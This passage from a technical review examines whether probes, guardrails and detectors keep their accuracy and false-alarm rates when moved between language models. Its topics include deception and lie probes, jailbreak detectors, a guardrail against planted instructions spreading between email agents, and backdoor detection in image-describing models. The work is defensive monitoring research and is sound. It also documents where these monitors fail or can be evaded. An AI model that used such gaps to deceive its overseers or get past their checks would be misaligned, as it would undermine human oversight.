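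To test the maps, Chen and colleagues started processing text in one model and finished in the other, then measured how well the combination predicted the next token. Mapping Gemma-2-9B down to Gemma-2-2B gave a prediction loss 8% higher than the 2B model's own, while mapping up from 2B to 9B gave a loss 39% higher than the 9B model's own. The downward map also did better, by a smaller margin, in the other two families they tested, Pythia and GPT-2. This helps anyone who develops a probe on a small model, because moving it to a large one uses only the downward map.

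On eight classification tasks, probes moved from Pythia-70M to Pythia-160M were on average about as accurate as probes fitted on the larger model. Accuracy depends on the threshold as well as the ranking, so this is slightly stronger evidence than a similar AUC would be. But both models are tiny by current standards and learned from the same data, so this is about as easy as a transfer between separately trained models can be.

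A related experiment moved *steering vectors* between the two Gemma models, with more uneven results. A steering vector is a direction that experimenters add to or strengthen in a model's activations to change its output, in this case the language of its replies. The moved vectors worked well for some languages and poorly for others, with few in between. A map that reproduces activations well on average can still lose a particular direction, and the average error doesn't show which one.

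Each map works for only one pair of models. Oozeer and colleagues (2025), whose method Bakker and Louizos describe as similar, also fit a separate map for each pair, but use it to move interventions on activations. Pairs from the same family are also easier to work with because, unlike models from different families, they usually split text into the same tokens, so their activations can be paired at every position.

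### Describing activations by their distance from shared examples

Bakker and Louizos avoid learning a map by describing each activation through its relation to a fixed list of examples, the *anchors*. Every model processes the same anchors in the same order. The distance between two activation vectors u and v is the angle between them,

s(u, v) = arccos[ u · v / (|u| |v|) ],

and a prompt x becomes a list of its distances from the k anchors:

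R(x) = [s(g(x), g(a₁)), …, s(g(x), g(a_k))].

Here g(x) joins the activations from all the model's layers, which gives 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers for Llama-3.1-8B. R(x) has only k numbers, 300 or 600 in these experiments, whatever the size of the model. Using every layer also avoids having to match layers between the two models.

A toy example with three anchors shows why this can work. Anchor 1 is a request for help with a burglary, anchor 2 is a question about bread, and anchor 3 is a question about poetry. Each activation has two numbers, so a compass direction describes it. The probe scores a prompt by taking its average distance from anchors 2 and 3 and subtracting its distance from anchor 1. A positive score counts as harmful. The new prompt asks how to pick a neighbour's lock.

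| Model | Directions of the anchors | Direction of the prompt | Distances | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 0°, 60°, 120° | 20° | 20°, 40°, 100° | +50 |
| Target with its axes turned by 90° | 90°, 150°, 210° | 110° | 20°, 40°, 100° | +50 |
| Target that places the prompt near the bread question | 90°, 150°, 210° | 170° | 80°, 20°, 40° | −50 |

Rotating the axes changes every activation but none of the distances, so the anchored probe gives the same score. If a copied probe read the first of the two activations, its input would change from 0.94 to −0.34 (for a vector of length 1). The third row shows a model that organises the examples differently, and the anchored probe fails there too. The method assumes that both models place a prompt in the same position relative to the anchors.

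That assumption is stricter than it may look. Rotating all the activations, or multiplying them by one positive number, doesn't change the angles. Stretching the activations in one direction does, and so does adding the same vector to every activation, because angles are measured from the origin. A learned affine map can correct for both of these changes.

Bakker and Louizos tested the assumption directly. They computed the distances between all pairs of 600 anchors in two models, shuffled the anchors of one model and had an algorithm match the two sets using only the distances. It matched 20.7% of the anchors correctly, compared with 0.16% for random matching. The models therefore organise these examples in partly similar ways, though the similarity is greater within a family. On the Toxic-chat prompts, the algorithm correctly matched 47% of the anchors between models of the same family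 and 5% between models of different families.

### How much performance survives

The main experiments covered three kinds of task:

- *Trivia*: which option in a multiple-choice question the model will choose, or which one is correct. The questions came from TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), SciQ (science) and MMLU (here, general knowledge).
- *Unsafe replies*: whether a model's reply is unsafe. The prompts came from the BeaverTails and Toxic-chat collections, each model wrote its own replies, and another model, Llama Guard 3, labelled them.
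- *Maths*: whether a solution will turn out to be correct, judged from the activations over its first 128 tokens.

Bakker and Louizos used six models of 3 to 8 billion parameters for the trivia and safety tasks, and four models of 4 to 12 billion for maths. They tested each model in turn as the target, using probes from the others. They report the average result over all the source probes and the result for the probe that had done best on the other source models. They call selecting this probe "calibration", but it doesn't adjust any scores or thresholds.

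The table gives AUCs for the two-option versions of the trivia tasks and for the other two tasks. A *native* probe is fitted on the target itself. The last column compares the chosen probe with the native anchored probe, counting only AUC above 0.5.

| What the probe predicts | Native, ordinary | Native, anchored | Moved, average | Moved, chosen | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct option, SciQ | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.992 | 0.993 | over 99% |
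| Correct option, MMLU | 0.948 | 0.962 | 0.959 | 0.962 | 100% |
| Correct option, TruthfulQA | 0.894 | 0.891 | 0.725 | 0.731 | 59% |
| Unsafe reply, BeaverTails | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.811 | 0.864 | 81% |
| Unsafe reply, Toxic-chat | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.816 | 0.836 | 90% |
| Correct maths solution | 0.779 | 0.818 | 0.752 | 0.780 | 88% |

The paper reports that moved probes keep, on average, 99% of the above-chance AUC for predicting the model's own choice of option, 91% for the correct option, 88% for maths and 85% for unsafe replies. Moved probes do much better than copied probes and require no labels from the target. On maths, the moved probe did as well as an ordinary probe fitted on the target.

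The result on TruthfulQA was much worse than the 91% for the correct option. The moved probe's AUC was 0.731 and the native probe's was 0.891, so the moved probe kept (0.731 − 0.5)/(0.891 − 0.5), or about 59%, of the native probe's above-chance AUC. This figure is an average, and results varied between models. On Llama-3.2-3B, probes from the other five models had an average AUC of 0.464, slightly worse than guessing, although a native probe worked well. Excluding Llama-3.2-3B as a target raises the average over source probes from 0.725 to about 0.78, still well below the native average.

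Losses were larger when false alarms had to be rare. At a false-positive rate of 10%, native anchored probes caught 82% of the unsafe replies on BeaverTails, while the chosen moved probes caught 63.5%. The share of unsafe replies missed therefore doubled, from 18% to about 37%, although the AUC fell by less than 0.09. Recall fell from 66% to 53% on Toxic-chat and from 49% to 39% on maths. On TruthfulQA, the moved probes had a recall of 34%, compared with 10% for random scores. These figures again assume that the threshold is reset for the target, which requires labels.

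One side experiment suggests that the old threshold wouldn't work on the target model. Bakker and Louizos also tried a small neural network in place of the linear probe. Both kinds of probe standardized the distances using averages and spreads from the source model. The transferred network did badly, with AUCs of 0.577 on BeaverTails and 0.629 on Toxic-chat. Taking the averages and spreads from the target's anchors instead raised the AUCs to 0.765 and 0.780, so the distances evidently have different scales in different models. The same change moved a linear probe's AUC by only about 0.01, but a uniform shift in the distances would put the old threshold in the wrong place without changing a linear probe's AUC.

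None of the baselines is a text-only classifier like the one Tsatsos used, so they also leave open whether such a classifier would do as well as the probe. An anchored probe measures how much a reply resembles a set of example prompts, and on the safety tasks a good text classifier might do something similar without access to either model. The same applies to maths if the probe partly detects hard problems, since when one model fails on a problem, other models are likely to fail on it too. This objection is weaker for trivia, because the options were in random order and the wording doesn't give away the answer.

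On the safety tasks, changing the training data lowered AUC more than changing the model did. A native anchored probe trained on Toxic-chat had an AUC of 0.875 on Toxic-chat. A probe on the same model trained on BeaverTails had an AUC of 0.702 on Toxic-chat, and changing the model as well lowered this to 0.651. When the training data came from Toxic-chat and the test data from BeaverTails, changing the data lowered AUC by 0.094 and changing the model lowered it by a further 0.059. Testing a moved probe on held-out examples from its original dataset is therefore likely to underestimate the total loss.

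### From small models to large ones

Developing a probe on a small model saves computing time. Bakker and Louizos compared different directions of probe transfer between three Llama 3 models, with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters. The task was to predict which of two options was correct in MMLU questions, this time drawn from all subjects.

| Probe fitted on | AUC on 1B | AUC on 8B | AUC on 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
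| 1B | 0.682 | 0.865 | 0.948 |
| 8B | 0.512 | 0.873 | 0.953 |
| 70B | 0.505 | 0.760 | 0.960 |

A probe fitted on the 1B model does almost as well on the 70B model as a probe fitted on the 70B model itself, with an AUC of 0.948 compared with 0.960. The 70B model's probe is no better than guessing on the 1B model. Bakker and Louizos suggest that the features the 1B probe uses remain informative in larger models, while probes fitted on large models rely on finer distinctions that the 1B model lacks or encodes differently.

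The oddest result in the table is in the top row, where the 1B probe does far better on the 70B model than on the model it was fitted on. A simpler explanation is that the moved probe may mainly detect which option the model is about to *choose*. Probes for the model's choice move between models almost perfectly, with AUCs of 0.98 or more. When a model is usually right, the option it chooses is usually the correct one, so a probe that detects the choice will also appear to detect the correct answer.

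If this explanation is right, a moved probe's AUC should roughly equal the share of questions that the target model answers correctly. The two are equal if the two options are correct equally often and the probe reads only the model's choice, though the AUC can be somewhat higher if the model is less decided when it is wrong. In the main experiment, the six models answered 69% of TruthfulQA questions correctly, and the moved probes' average AUC was 0.725. The corresponding figures were 87% and 0.959 on MMLU, and 96% and 0.992 on SciQ. Every probe moved to Llama-3.2-3B failed on TruthfulQA, where that model answered 56% of the questions correctly. Over all 36 combinations of target and trivia task, the rank correlation between the target's accuracy and the moved probes' AUC was 0.976.

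The explanation remains a conjecture, but it affects how useful the 0.948 result is. People want a probe for the correct answer mainly to detect when a model is wrong, and a probe that tracks the model's choice would mislead them in exactly those cases. Scoring the moved probes only on questions that the target answers wrongly would show which of the two they track. They should score the right option higher if they track the correct answer, and the wrong one higher if they track the model's choice.

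A weak target can also lack the information a probe needs. The native probe on the 1B model had an AUC of only 0.682, so a moved probe was unlikely to do well there. But the native probe on Llama-3.2-3B was strong on TruthfulQA, so that model's activations contain the correct answer in a form that probes from other models don't detect.

Probes for unsafe replies transferred equally well within and between size groups, with an average AUC of 0.814 in both cases. Transfer within a model family worked slightly better than transfer between families (0.849 compared with 0.808). The direction of transfer mattered more. A BeaverTails probe had an AUC of 0.829 when moved from Llama-3.1-8B to Mistral-7B, but 0.429 when moved from Mistral to Llama. Mistral was the worst source of the six models for unsafe replies but one of the better targets, so a good result in one direction is weak evidence of a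 good result in the other.

### When the target comes from another family

Choosing a source probe by its performance on other available models works best when the target resembles those models. Bakker and Louizos therefore fixed their probes and then tested them on models outside the original group. For trivia and safety, these were OLMo-3-7B, Google's Gemma-3-12B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. For maths, only GPT-OSS was new, because OLMo and Gemma were already in the group.

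Trivia probes did as well as before, with average AUCs of 0.902 to 0.944 for the correct option. The maths probes failed on GPT-OSS, with an AUC of 0.524, whereas a native anchored probe reached 0.787. Halving the training data made little difference, with 0.531 for the moved probe and 0.785 for the native one. A linear probe can therefore use the same kind of distances to predict whether a GPT-OSS solution will be correct, but not with the weights learned on the other four models.

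The cause is unknown. GPT-OSS was the only *mixture-of-experts* model in the maths experiment, meaning that each layer contains many small networks and sends each token through only a few of them. Bakker and Louizos mention this as a possible reason but can't separate it from other differences in design and training. The success on trivia shows that anchored probes can work on a mixture-of-experts model. The text may also matter. GPT-OSS ran at a "medium" reasoning setting, where it drafts its reasoning before answering, so its first 128 tokens may be a different sort of text from the opening of a solution by Llama or Gemma. Running GPT-OSS at several reasoning settings, or testing another mixture-of-experts model that answers directly, would help to separate these explanations.

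For unsafe replies the results varied more, as the AUCs in this table show.

| Target | BeaverTails, moved | BeaverTails, native | Toxic-chat, moved | Toxic-chat, native | Unsafe replies, BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.792 | 0.951 | 0.876 | 0.896 | 1.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.630 | 0.856 | 0.726 | 0.869 | 4.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.575 | 0.852 | 0.669 | 0.731 | 1.5% |

The BeaverTails columns are unreliable because so few replies were unsafe. Each test used 200 prompts, so a rate of 1.5% means three unsafe replies. If one of the three falls from the top of the ranking to the bottom, the AUC drops by a third. The standard error for the moved probes on GPT-OSS was 0.126, and one of the three test sets for OLMo contained no unsafe replies. On Toxic-chat, where 9–12% of replies were unsafe, the moved probes did nearly as well as native ones on OLMo and clearly worse on Gemma,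 though the Gemma figure has a standard error of 0.114. The shortage of unsafe replies can't fully explain the losses, since the native probes were tested on the same few and did much better.

A native probe works in most of these cases, so the failures resemble the "drift" after a model update more than the erasure of information. They are harder to repair than drift, though, because a developer who updates a model can pair its activations with the old version's, while an anchored probe depends on the two models already being organised alike. The source models' results also showed no sign that the maths probes would fail on GPT-OSS.

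Bakker and Louizos looked for a way to predict, without labels, when a probe will transfer poorly. They measured how similar the distances between anchors were in two models and compared this with how well probes transferred between them. The rank correlations were only 0.15 to 0.27, depending on the measure of success, and on Toxic-chat one of them was about zero. They conclude that no single measure of this kind reliably predicts an individual transfer. The target's accuracy predicts transfer well on trivia, but measuring accuracy requires labels, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

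### Whether small models are fair proxies

Researchers also use small models to choose the layer, training data and type of probe, then fit a new probe on the large model instead of moving the original. This depends on probes behaving alike in models of different sizes. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, examined this in four sizes of Gemma 3, from 1 to 27 billion parameters, fitting new linear probes for each.

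In the main dataset, the model answers factual questions under a hidden instruction either to be honest or to lie. Kumar tested the resulting probes on replies in eight styles, such as pirate talk, slang and formal academic prose. Two other datasets cover deceptive characters in roleplay and answers that contradict what the model appears to believe.

| | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
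| AUC on the main dataset | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Depth of the best layer | 31% | 97% | 48% | 44% |
| Average AUC over eight new styles | 0.652 | 0.759 | 0.609 | 0.485 |
| AUC of the roleplay probe on contradicted beliefs | 0.797 | 0.854 | 0.433 | 0.222 |

Model size makes no difference on the main dataset, probably because the dataset is easy, so the 1B model looks like a perfect stand-in for the 27B one. In 29–41% of the supposedly deceptive examples, the model had ignored the instruction and given the correct answer. At both sizes where Kumar checked, the probes detected these examples just as well as real lies, so they seem to detect the instruction to lie more than the lie itself. Kumar also cites a 2025 study by Boxo and colleagues, in which deception probes were near chance on Qwen models of 1.5 billion parameters and reached 0.8–0.9 on those of 7 to 14 billion. Whether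 a small model seems adequate can therefore depend on the test.

With new styles, the probes did best on the 4B model and fell to chance on the 27B model. Kumar suggests that larger models follow style instructions more faithfully, which overwrites the superficial cues the probes rely on. In a second experiment, Kumar added four of the styles to the training data, and the AUC on the other four rose to 0.979 for the 4B model and 0.983 for the 27B model. Kumar concludes that narrow training data caused the entire decline with size.

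The paper's results suggest that much of the decline came from the choice of layer. In the second experiment, Kumar also tested probes trained without the added styles, reading layer 34 of the 27B model instead of layer 27. Their average AUC over the eight styles was about 0.92, compared with 0.485 in the first experiment. The equivalent figure for the 4B model was 0.91, so the difference between the two sizes had vanished before the extra training data was added. That data then raised AUC on unfamiliar styles by about 0.06 at both sizes. More varied training data seems to help, but the choice of layer apparently mattered far more for the 27B model, even though probes at both layers did extremely well on the main dataset.

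The best layer was a third of the way through the 1B model, almost at the end of the 4B model and near the middle of the two larger ones, so a layer picked on a small model may not be the best one for a larger model. The estimates are very uncertain, with intervals that cover most of each network, because many layers score almost equally well on such an easy dataset. Anchored probes that use all the layers avoid having to choose one, but they can still carry over whatever the source probe learned from narrow data.

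The clearest evidence against treating a small model as a fair proxy comes from transfer between kinds of deception. On the 4B model, a probe trained on roleplay had an AUC of 0.854 on contradicted beliefs. The equivalent probe on the 27B model had an AUC of 0.222, so it usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than dishonest ones. A developer who had tested only the 4B model would have been encouraged to use the probe as a general deception detector, with no reason to expect this reversal. The choice of layer doesn't seem to be responsible, because average transfer between datasets on the 27B model got slightly worse when Kumar refitted the probes at the layer that suited the target dataset. The averages in that check are higher than those in the main comparison (0.60 and 0.42 before refitting), so the exact size of the loss is uncertain. All the evidence also comes from one model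 family and a single-author preprint.

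## Whether a fixed alarm threshold keeps its error rates

The experiments on updated and unrelated language models mostly measured ranking, or recall with a new threshold for each target. To test whether an old threshold still works, a researcher sets it to flag a stated share of harmless cases, say 5%, freezes it, and counts how many new harmless cases it flags. Three studies from 2026 do this but change only the text, not the language model. A fourth changes the model, but its threshold had no stated false-alarm rate.

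### A guardrail with no alarms in calibration

AI agents that answer email can spread a planted instruction when one agent copies it into a reply that another agent reads. DonkeyRail, a public guardrail against this, compares each reply with the ten records that the agent retrieved. A logistic regression combines three measures of textual overlap into a score.

Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, calibrated DonkeyRail separately for two language models, gpt-6-luna and gpt-6.1-sol. Each model wrote 192 harmless replies. For half of them, the user had asked the model to quote a record or reuse it as a template. Xiao set each threshold just above the fourth-highest score, which allows at most three alarms in 192, or 1.6%. Neither model's replies caused any alarms, so each model's four highest scores were tied.

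Each model then wrote 192 more harmless replies to differently worded requests, with records in different formats. The models, the classifier and the four kinds of task stayed the same. The frozen thresholds flagged 15 of Luna's replies (7.8%) and 69 of Sol's (35.9%). If the new replies had come from the same distribution as the old ones, the expected number of alarms would have been at most one per model, because each new score would then be no more likely than any of the 192 old ones to be the highest.

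The calibration set was less informative than 192 unrelated replies would have been, because its 192 replies came from only 24 request templates, each used with eight records. In an earlier round of the experiment, the calibration and test replies shared templates, and the calibrated threshold caused no false alarms in the test. Sharing templates makes a test too easy, as a random split did in the goat and ibex experiment.

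Xiao also measured the guardrail's recall on 19 of Luna's replies that passed on a planted instruction, which the next two agents then both carried out. The guardrail caught 11 of the 19 at its default threshold of 0.5 and only one at the calibrated threshold. The drop comes from requiring few false alarms of a classifier that ranks replies poorly, not from a transfer failure, since both counts use the same 19 replies. The guardrail's AUC for telling these replies from the harmless ones was 0.64, and the default threshold flagged 36% of Luna's harmless replies. No threshold could have given both high recall and few false alarms. Recall on Sol is undefined because Sol passed on no instructions.

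Xiao found a simpler error in the guardrail's published results. The code estimated error rates by interpolating between points on a curve instead of counting cases. For one version of the classifier, interpolation gave a false-positive rate of 50%, but a direct count gave 1.5% (23 of 1,500).

### Curated prompts and real users

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested detectors of *jailbreaks*, prompts written to get round a model's safety training. Four of the detectors read the model's internals:

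- MTK compares a prompt's activations at each layer with those of 1,600 reference prompts, half harmless and half harmful. It scores how unusual the order of the nearest references is.
- A linear probe learns to separate the same harmless and harmful reference prompts.
- GradSafe compares gradients, the weight changes that training on a prompt would call for, with those of prompts known to be safe or unsafe.
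- HiddenDetect looks for signs of refusal in the activations.

The fifth, windowed perplexity, reads only the text and flags prompts containing stretches that a language model rates as improbable.

The team set a threshold for each detector on each of four chat models so that it flagged 5% of 200 harmless prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. They then applied the same thresholds to 500 harmless prompts from ToxicChat, which real users had typed. The table shows the share of these flagged.

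| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

A threshold based on 200 prompts will miss its target somewhat by chance. Tehabsim and colleagues calculate that chance could explain rates up to about 9%, but 16 of the 20 rates are higher. On WildChat, another collection of real users' prompts, the rate exceeded 5% for 19 of the 20 combinations.

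Part of the reason is that MTK and the linear probe also use Dolly prompts as examples of harmless text, so other Dolly prompts get unusually low scores and the threshold ends up too low. This can't be the whole explanation, because windowed perplexity uses no reference prompts and still flagged too much on all four models. The size of the calibration set doesn't explain it either, because MTK had a lower false-positive rate when the team calibrated it on equally few ToxicChat prompts than when they used Dolly.

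Resetting the thresholds on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts brought MTK's false-positive rate down to 3.2–5.4%, but it also lowered recall, because the old thresholds had caught more attacks by flagging more prompts of every kind. The linear probe's average recall over twelve kinds of jailbreak fell from 95% to 71% on Llama-2 and from 77% to 40% on Vicuna.

Recall after the reset was also very uneven. On Llama-3, MTK caught 96% of one kind of jailbreak and 0.2% of another, although its AUC for the second kind was 0.918. Recall can be this low even when the AUC is high. If every attack of one kind scored higher than 92% of harmless prompts but lower than the top 5%, the AUC would be 0.92, but a threshold with a 5% false-positive rate would catch none of them. On Llama-2, recall for the same kind of jailbreak rose from 11% to 100% as the false-positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. When scores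 are bunched this tightly, a small error in the threshold can make the detector miss most of these attacks.

A stricter limit on false positives lowers recall. With thresholds set for a 1% false-positive rate, none of the four detectors that read model internals averaged more than 42% recall on any model.

### Good ranking without a portable threshold

A watermark is a statistical pattern that a language model leaves in its text, controlled by a secret key that also lets anyone who has it test for the pattern. A false alarm means wrongly attributing a text to the model. *SAC-Copula* (Li and He, 2026) introduces a watermark for diffusion language models, which fill in many words at once instead of writing from left to right. Its detector needs examples of unwatermarked text to weigh the evidence from different positions and to set the threshold.

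A watermark detector was calibrated on 500 texts from each of four sources: the model's own unwatermarked answers, human answers to similar questions, web pages and Wikipedia. The model and the watermark stayed the same throughout. Thresholds set on Wikipedia for false-positive rates of 1% and 5% flagged 6.5% and 21% of the model's own unwatermarked answers. Thresholds set on the model's own answers for the same rates did much better on 2,000 news-like texts, where they flagged 0.95% and 5.5%. The source hardly affected ranking, with AUCs between 0.986 and 0.990, so AUC did not indicate which thresholds would fail.

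The number of calibration texts affected the false-positive rate even when the source stayed the same. The table shows the rates when Li and He calibrated and tested the detector on the model's own answers.

| Calibration texts | Promised 1% | Promised 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 28.9% | 34.3% |
| 100 | 13.0% | 19.6% |
| 200 | 5.1% | 11.2% |
| 500 | 0.5% | 8.5% |

Random error in the threshold can't explain the first row, because a threshold near the highest of 50 scores should flag only a few per cent of new texts on average. The likely cause is overfitting. The detector also uses the calibration texts to estimate how the evidence at different positions varies together, so it may give those texts less extreme scores than new ones. Fitting the detector on one set of texts and setting the threshold on another would avoid this.

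Recalibrating the detector on news-like text unexpectedly made its false-positive rates on such text worse, at 2.95% and 7.55%. Overfitting might also explain this. Li and He rightly don't conclude from this one test that recalibrating on the target is harmful.

### A threshold that worked on three models

Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *HalluProbe*, kept the data the same and changed the model. Their detector looks for backdoors in models that describe images. A *backdoor* is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants during training, such as calling a person a dog whenever the image contains a certain trigger. The detector doesn't need to know the trigger:

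1. Give the model 100 ordinary photographs and have it describe each one in two ways. One way amplifies hallucinations, by doubling the next-word scores the model gives for a very noisy copy of the photograph and subtracting those for the clean copy. The other way suppresses hallucinations.
2. Collect the words that appear only in the amplified descriptions.
3. Take the share of the most common word and subtract the share of the second most common. A backdoored model tends to repeat its target word, which makes this gap large.
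4. Flag the model if the gap exceeds 0.023.

Guo and colleagues chose an alarm threshold of 0.023 using versions of one model, LLaVA-NeXT-8B, with one type of backdoor. They then applied it unchanged to other versions of that model and to versions of InternVL2.5-8B and Qwen3-VL-8B. It wrongly flagged one of 24 clean versions of LLaVA and two of 24 for each of the other models. They tested six types of backdoor on each model, and for each type the threshold correctly flagged 19 to 24 of the 24 backdoored versions.

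Several things made this transfer easier than the others. The tester supplies the photographs, so changes in user traffic can't affect the test. The score is the difference between two shares of words, so its scale is the same in every model, whereas a probe's score depends on the scale and position of the model's activations. Few models scored close to the threshold. If Guo and colleagues had chosen a separate threshold for each combination, those thresholds would have ranged only from 0.018 to 0.027. The turtle classifier's thresholds on land were interchangeable for a similar reason.

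But the team chose this threshold to maximise accuracy, not to achieve a stated false-positive rate, so there is no target rate to compare with the result. The samples are also too small to estimate the actual rate precisely. Two false alarms in 24 are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate from 1% to 27%. The evidence is weaker still because the clean versions of each model are variants of a single release.

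### A lie detector that asks unrelated questions

Researchers tried moving a text-based detector between language models several years before these studies. Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *How to Catch an AI Liar*, defined a lie as a wrong answer to a question that the model normally answers correctly. Their detector needs no access to activations and no knowledge of the right answer:

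1. After a suspected lie, ask the model a yes-or-no question that has nothing to do with it, such as "Is it ever wrong to lie?" or one that makes no sense.
2. Reset the conversation to the point just after the suspected lie and ask the next question, until the model has answered all 48.
3. Code each answer aᵢ as 1 for yes and 0 for no, and compute score = b + w₁a₁ + … + w₄₈a₄₈.
4. Convert the score into a probability that the model lied.

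Pacchiardi and colleagues instructed GPT-3.5 to lie or be honest. They fitted the weights by logistic regression on the resulting lies and true answers, then froze the weights.

| Test | What changed | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| New topics | Data | Above 0.99 |
| Role-play with a motive to lie | Data | 0.76 |
| Agreeing with a user's wrong suggestion | Data | 0.42 |
| Alpaca-7B and Vicuna-7B, told to lie | Model | 0.88 and 0.80 |
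| Four versions of GPT-3 fine-tuned to lie | Both | 0.94–1.00 |
| Four versions of LLaMA-30B fine-tuned to lie | Both | 0.75–1.00 |
| Five versions of LLaMA-7B fine-tuned to lie | Both | 0.46–1.00 |

Most of these results are impressive for a detector built from one model's answers, although the worst are no better than guessing. They all measure how well the detector ranks lies against honest answers. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that one threshold would have worked in many of their experiments, but some would need a different one, and finding it takes labelled data. Based on the equation, a different threshold could be needed if a new model answers "yes" to a question more often than GPT-3.5 did, whether or not it has just lied. The weight for that question would then raise the scores of lies and honest answers alike, or lower them if the weight is negative.

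The detector's output also correlated strongly with the chance that the model would lie in its *next* answers, so it may be responding to that chance rather than to a lie already told. It could raise a false alarm when a prompt made a model likely to lie but the model hadn't lied yet, and miss a lie if the model was afterwards told to be truthful.

Later tests of lie detectors were less encouraging. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving trained 13 reasoning models to lie and used the models' written reasoning to check that they believed the opposite of what they said. Detectors worked better on more capable models when a prompt told the model to lie, but every detector based on activations or log-probabilities did much worse when the models had been trained to lie. This is indirect evidence about the basic 2023 detector, which uses only yes-or-no answers. Cooney and colleagues also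 found that many earlier models trained to lie don't verifiably believe the opposite of what they state, so both good and bad earlier results on such models are hard to interpret.

Anthropic cites *Liars' Bench*, a 2025 test by Kretschmar and colleagues, as finding that lie detectors fail to generalise across types of lie. One hypothesis Anthropic mentions is that detectors learn the wrong features when trained on lies the model wouldn't have produced by itself. If so, resetting the threshold wouldn't help, because the detector would also rank responses wrongly.

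### Resetting a threshold or rescaling the scores

If the ranking has survived, labelled data from the target can repair the threshold. The simplest method needs only harmless cases:

1. Draw n harmless cases at random from the target's normal use.
2. Score them with the unchanged classifier and sort the scores from highest to lowest.
3. For a promised false-positive rate α, let k be α(n + 1), rounded down.
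4. Flag a new case only if its score is above the k-th highest.

If new harmless cases come from the same distribution as the old ones, each is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places when ranked with the n old cases. Its chance of scoring above the k-th highest old score is therefore k/(n + 1), or slightly less if there are ties. With 200 old cases and a 5% target, k is 10 and the expected false-positive rate is 10/201, just under 5%.

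That rate is an average over many possible calibration sets. For a single set of 200, the true rate will usually lie between 2.5% and 8%, and for a set of 1,000, between about 3.7% and 6.4%. Somebody also has to check that the calibration cases are harmless, because undetected attacks among them would raise the threshold and lower recall.

*Platt scaling*, which John Platt proposed in 1999, converts scores into probabilities and needs both positive and negative cases:

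1. Label a random sample of the target's cases and score each one with the unchanged classifier.
2. Choose two numbers, A and B, so that the formula p = 1/(1 + e^−(As + B)) fits the labels as well as possible, where s is the score. "As well as possible" means minimising the sum of −log p over the positive cases and −log(1 − p) over the negative ones.
3. Report p instead of s for every new case.

In the earlier example of two normal curves, with means of 0 and 2 on the proxy, the best fit is A = 2 and B = −2 if half the cases are positive. A score of 1.5 then means a 73% probability. If every score on the target is 0.5 higher, A stays at 2 and B becomes −3, and the same score means a 50% probability.

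Platt scaling leaves the ranking unchanged as long as the slope A is positive. If A is near zero, the scores carry little information about the target, and if A is negative, the classifier ranks cases backwards there. The method estimates only two numbers, so it needs far fewer labels than training a new classifier. If positives are more common in the labelled sample than in normal use, the analyst also has to correct the odds for the base rate.

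### Estimating a rate from a few labels

Sometimes the aim is to estimate how common a behaviour is on the target, not to judge single cases. The Rogan-Gladen formula does this by assuming that recall and specificity carry over from the proxy. *Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, measures the classifier's errors on the target instead:

1. Run the classifier on N unlabelled cases from the target and calculate the share it flags.
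2. Draw n further cases at random, run the classifier on them and label them by hand.
3. For each labelled case, subtract the classifier's answer f from the true label y. The result is 1 for a miss, −1 for a false alarm and 0 for a correct answer.
4. Add the average of these differences to the share flagged in step 1.
5. Calculate the standard error as √[Var(f)/N + Var(y − f)/n]. The estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors is a 95% confidence interval.

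The earlier monitor's specificity fell to 0.90 on the target, so the Rogan-Gladen formula estimated a prevalence of 7.8% instead of the true 2%. The monitor flags 11.6% of 100,000 unlabelled prompts. If 2,000 labelled prompts contain the expected 4 misses and 196 false alarms, the correction is (4 − 196)/2,000 = −9.6 percentage points. Adding this to the 11.6% flag rate gives the correct prevalence of 2%.

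The estimate is unbiased however badly the classifier transfers, but it can be imprecise. Here its standard error is 0.68 percentage points, whereas ignoring the classifier and counting the positives among the 2,000 labelled prompts would give 0.31 points. The classifier increases the standard error because its false alarms vary more than the rare behaviour does. If its specificity were 0.995, the standard error would fall to 0.19 points, about the same as from labelling 5,300 prompts without the classifier.

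A refinement is to multiply the classifier's answers by a weight between 0 and 1 in both steps, using the weight that minimizes the standard error. For the monitor with a specificity of 0.90, the best weight is about 0.15, which gives a standard error of 0.29 points, barely smaller than using the labels alone.

### How many cases a check requires

Suppose a tester applies a frozen threshold to n harmless cases from the target and sees no alarms. If the true false-positive rate is f, the probability of this is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting that probability to 5% and solving for f gives a 95% upper bound of roughly 3/n. The bound is therefore about 1% for 300 cases and about 0.1% for 3,000. A single alarm among the 300 cases would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

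The calculation requires independent cases from the target and a threshold chosen before the tester saw them. Xiao's 192 calibration replies met none of these conditions for the new requests, so the absence of alarms among them does not show that the rate for those requests is below 1.6%.

Recall takes more work, because only positive cases count. To estimate a recall of r to within a margin d at 95% confidence takes about

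n = 1.96² · r(1 − r)/d²

positive cases. For a recall near 0.8 and a margin of 5 percentage points, n = 3.84 × 0.16/0.0025, or about 246. If 2% of cases are positive, a tester has to label some 12,300 random cases to find that many. By comparison, Xiao had 19 positives, and the 95% interval for the guardrail's recall at its default threshold ran from 35% to 77%.

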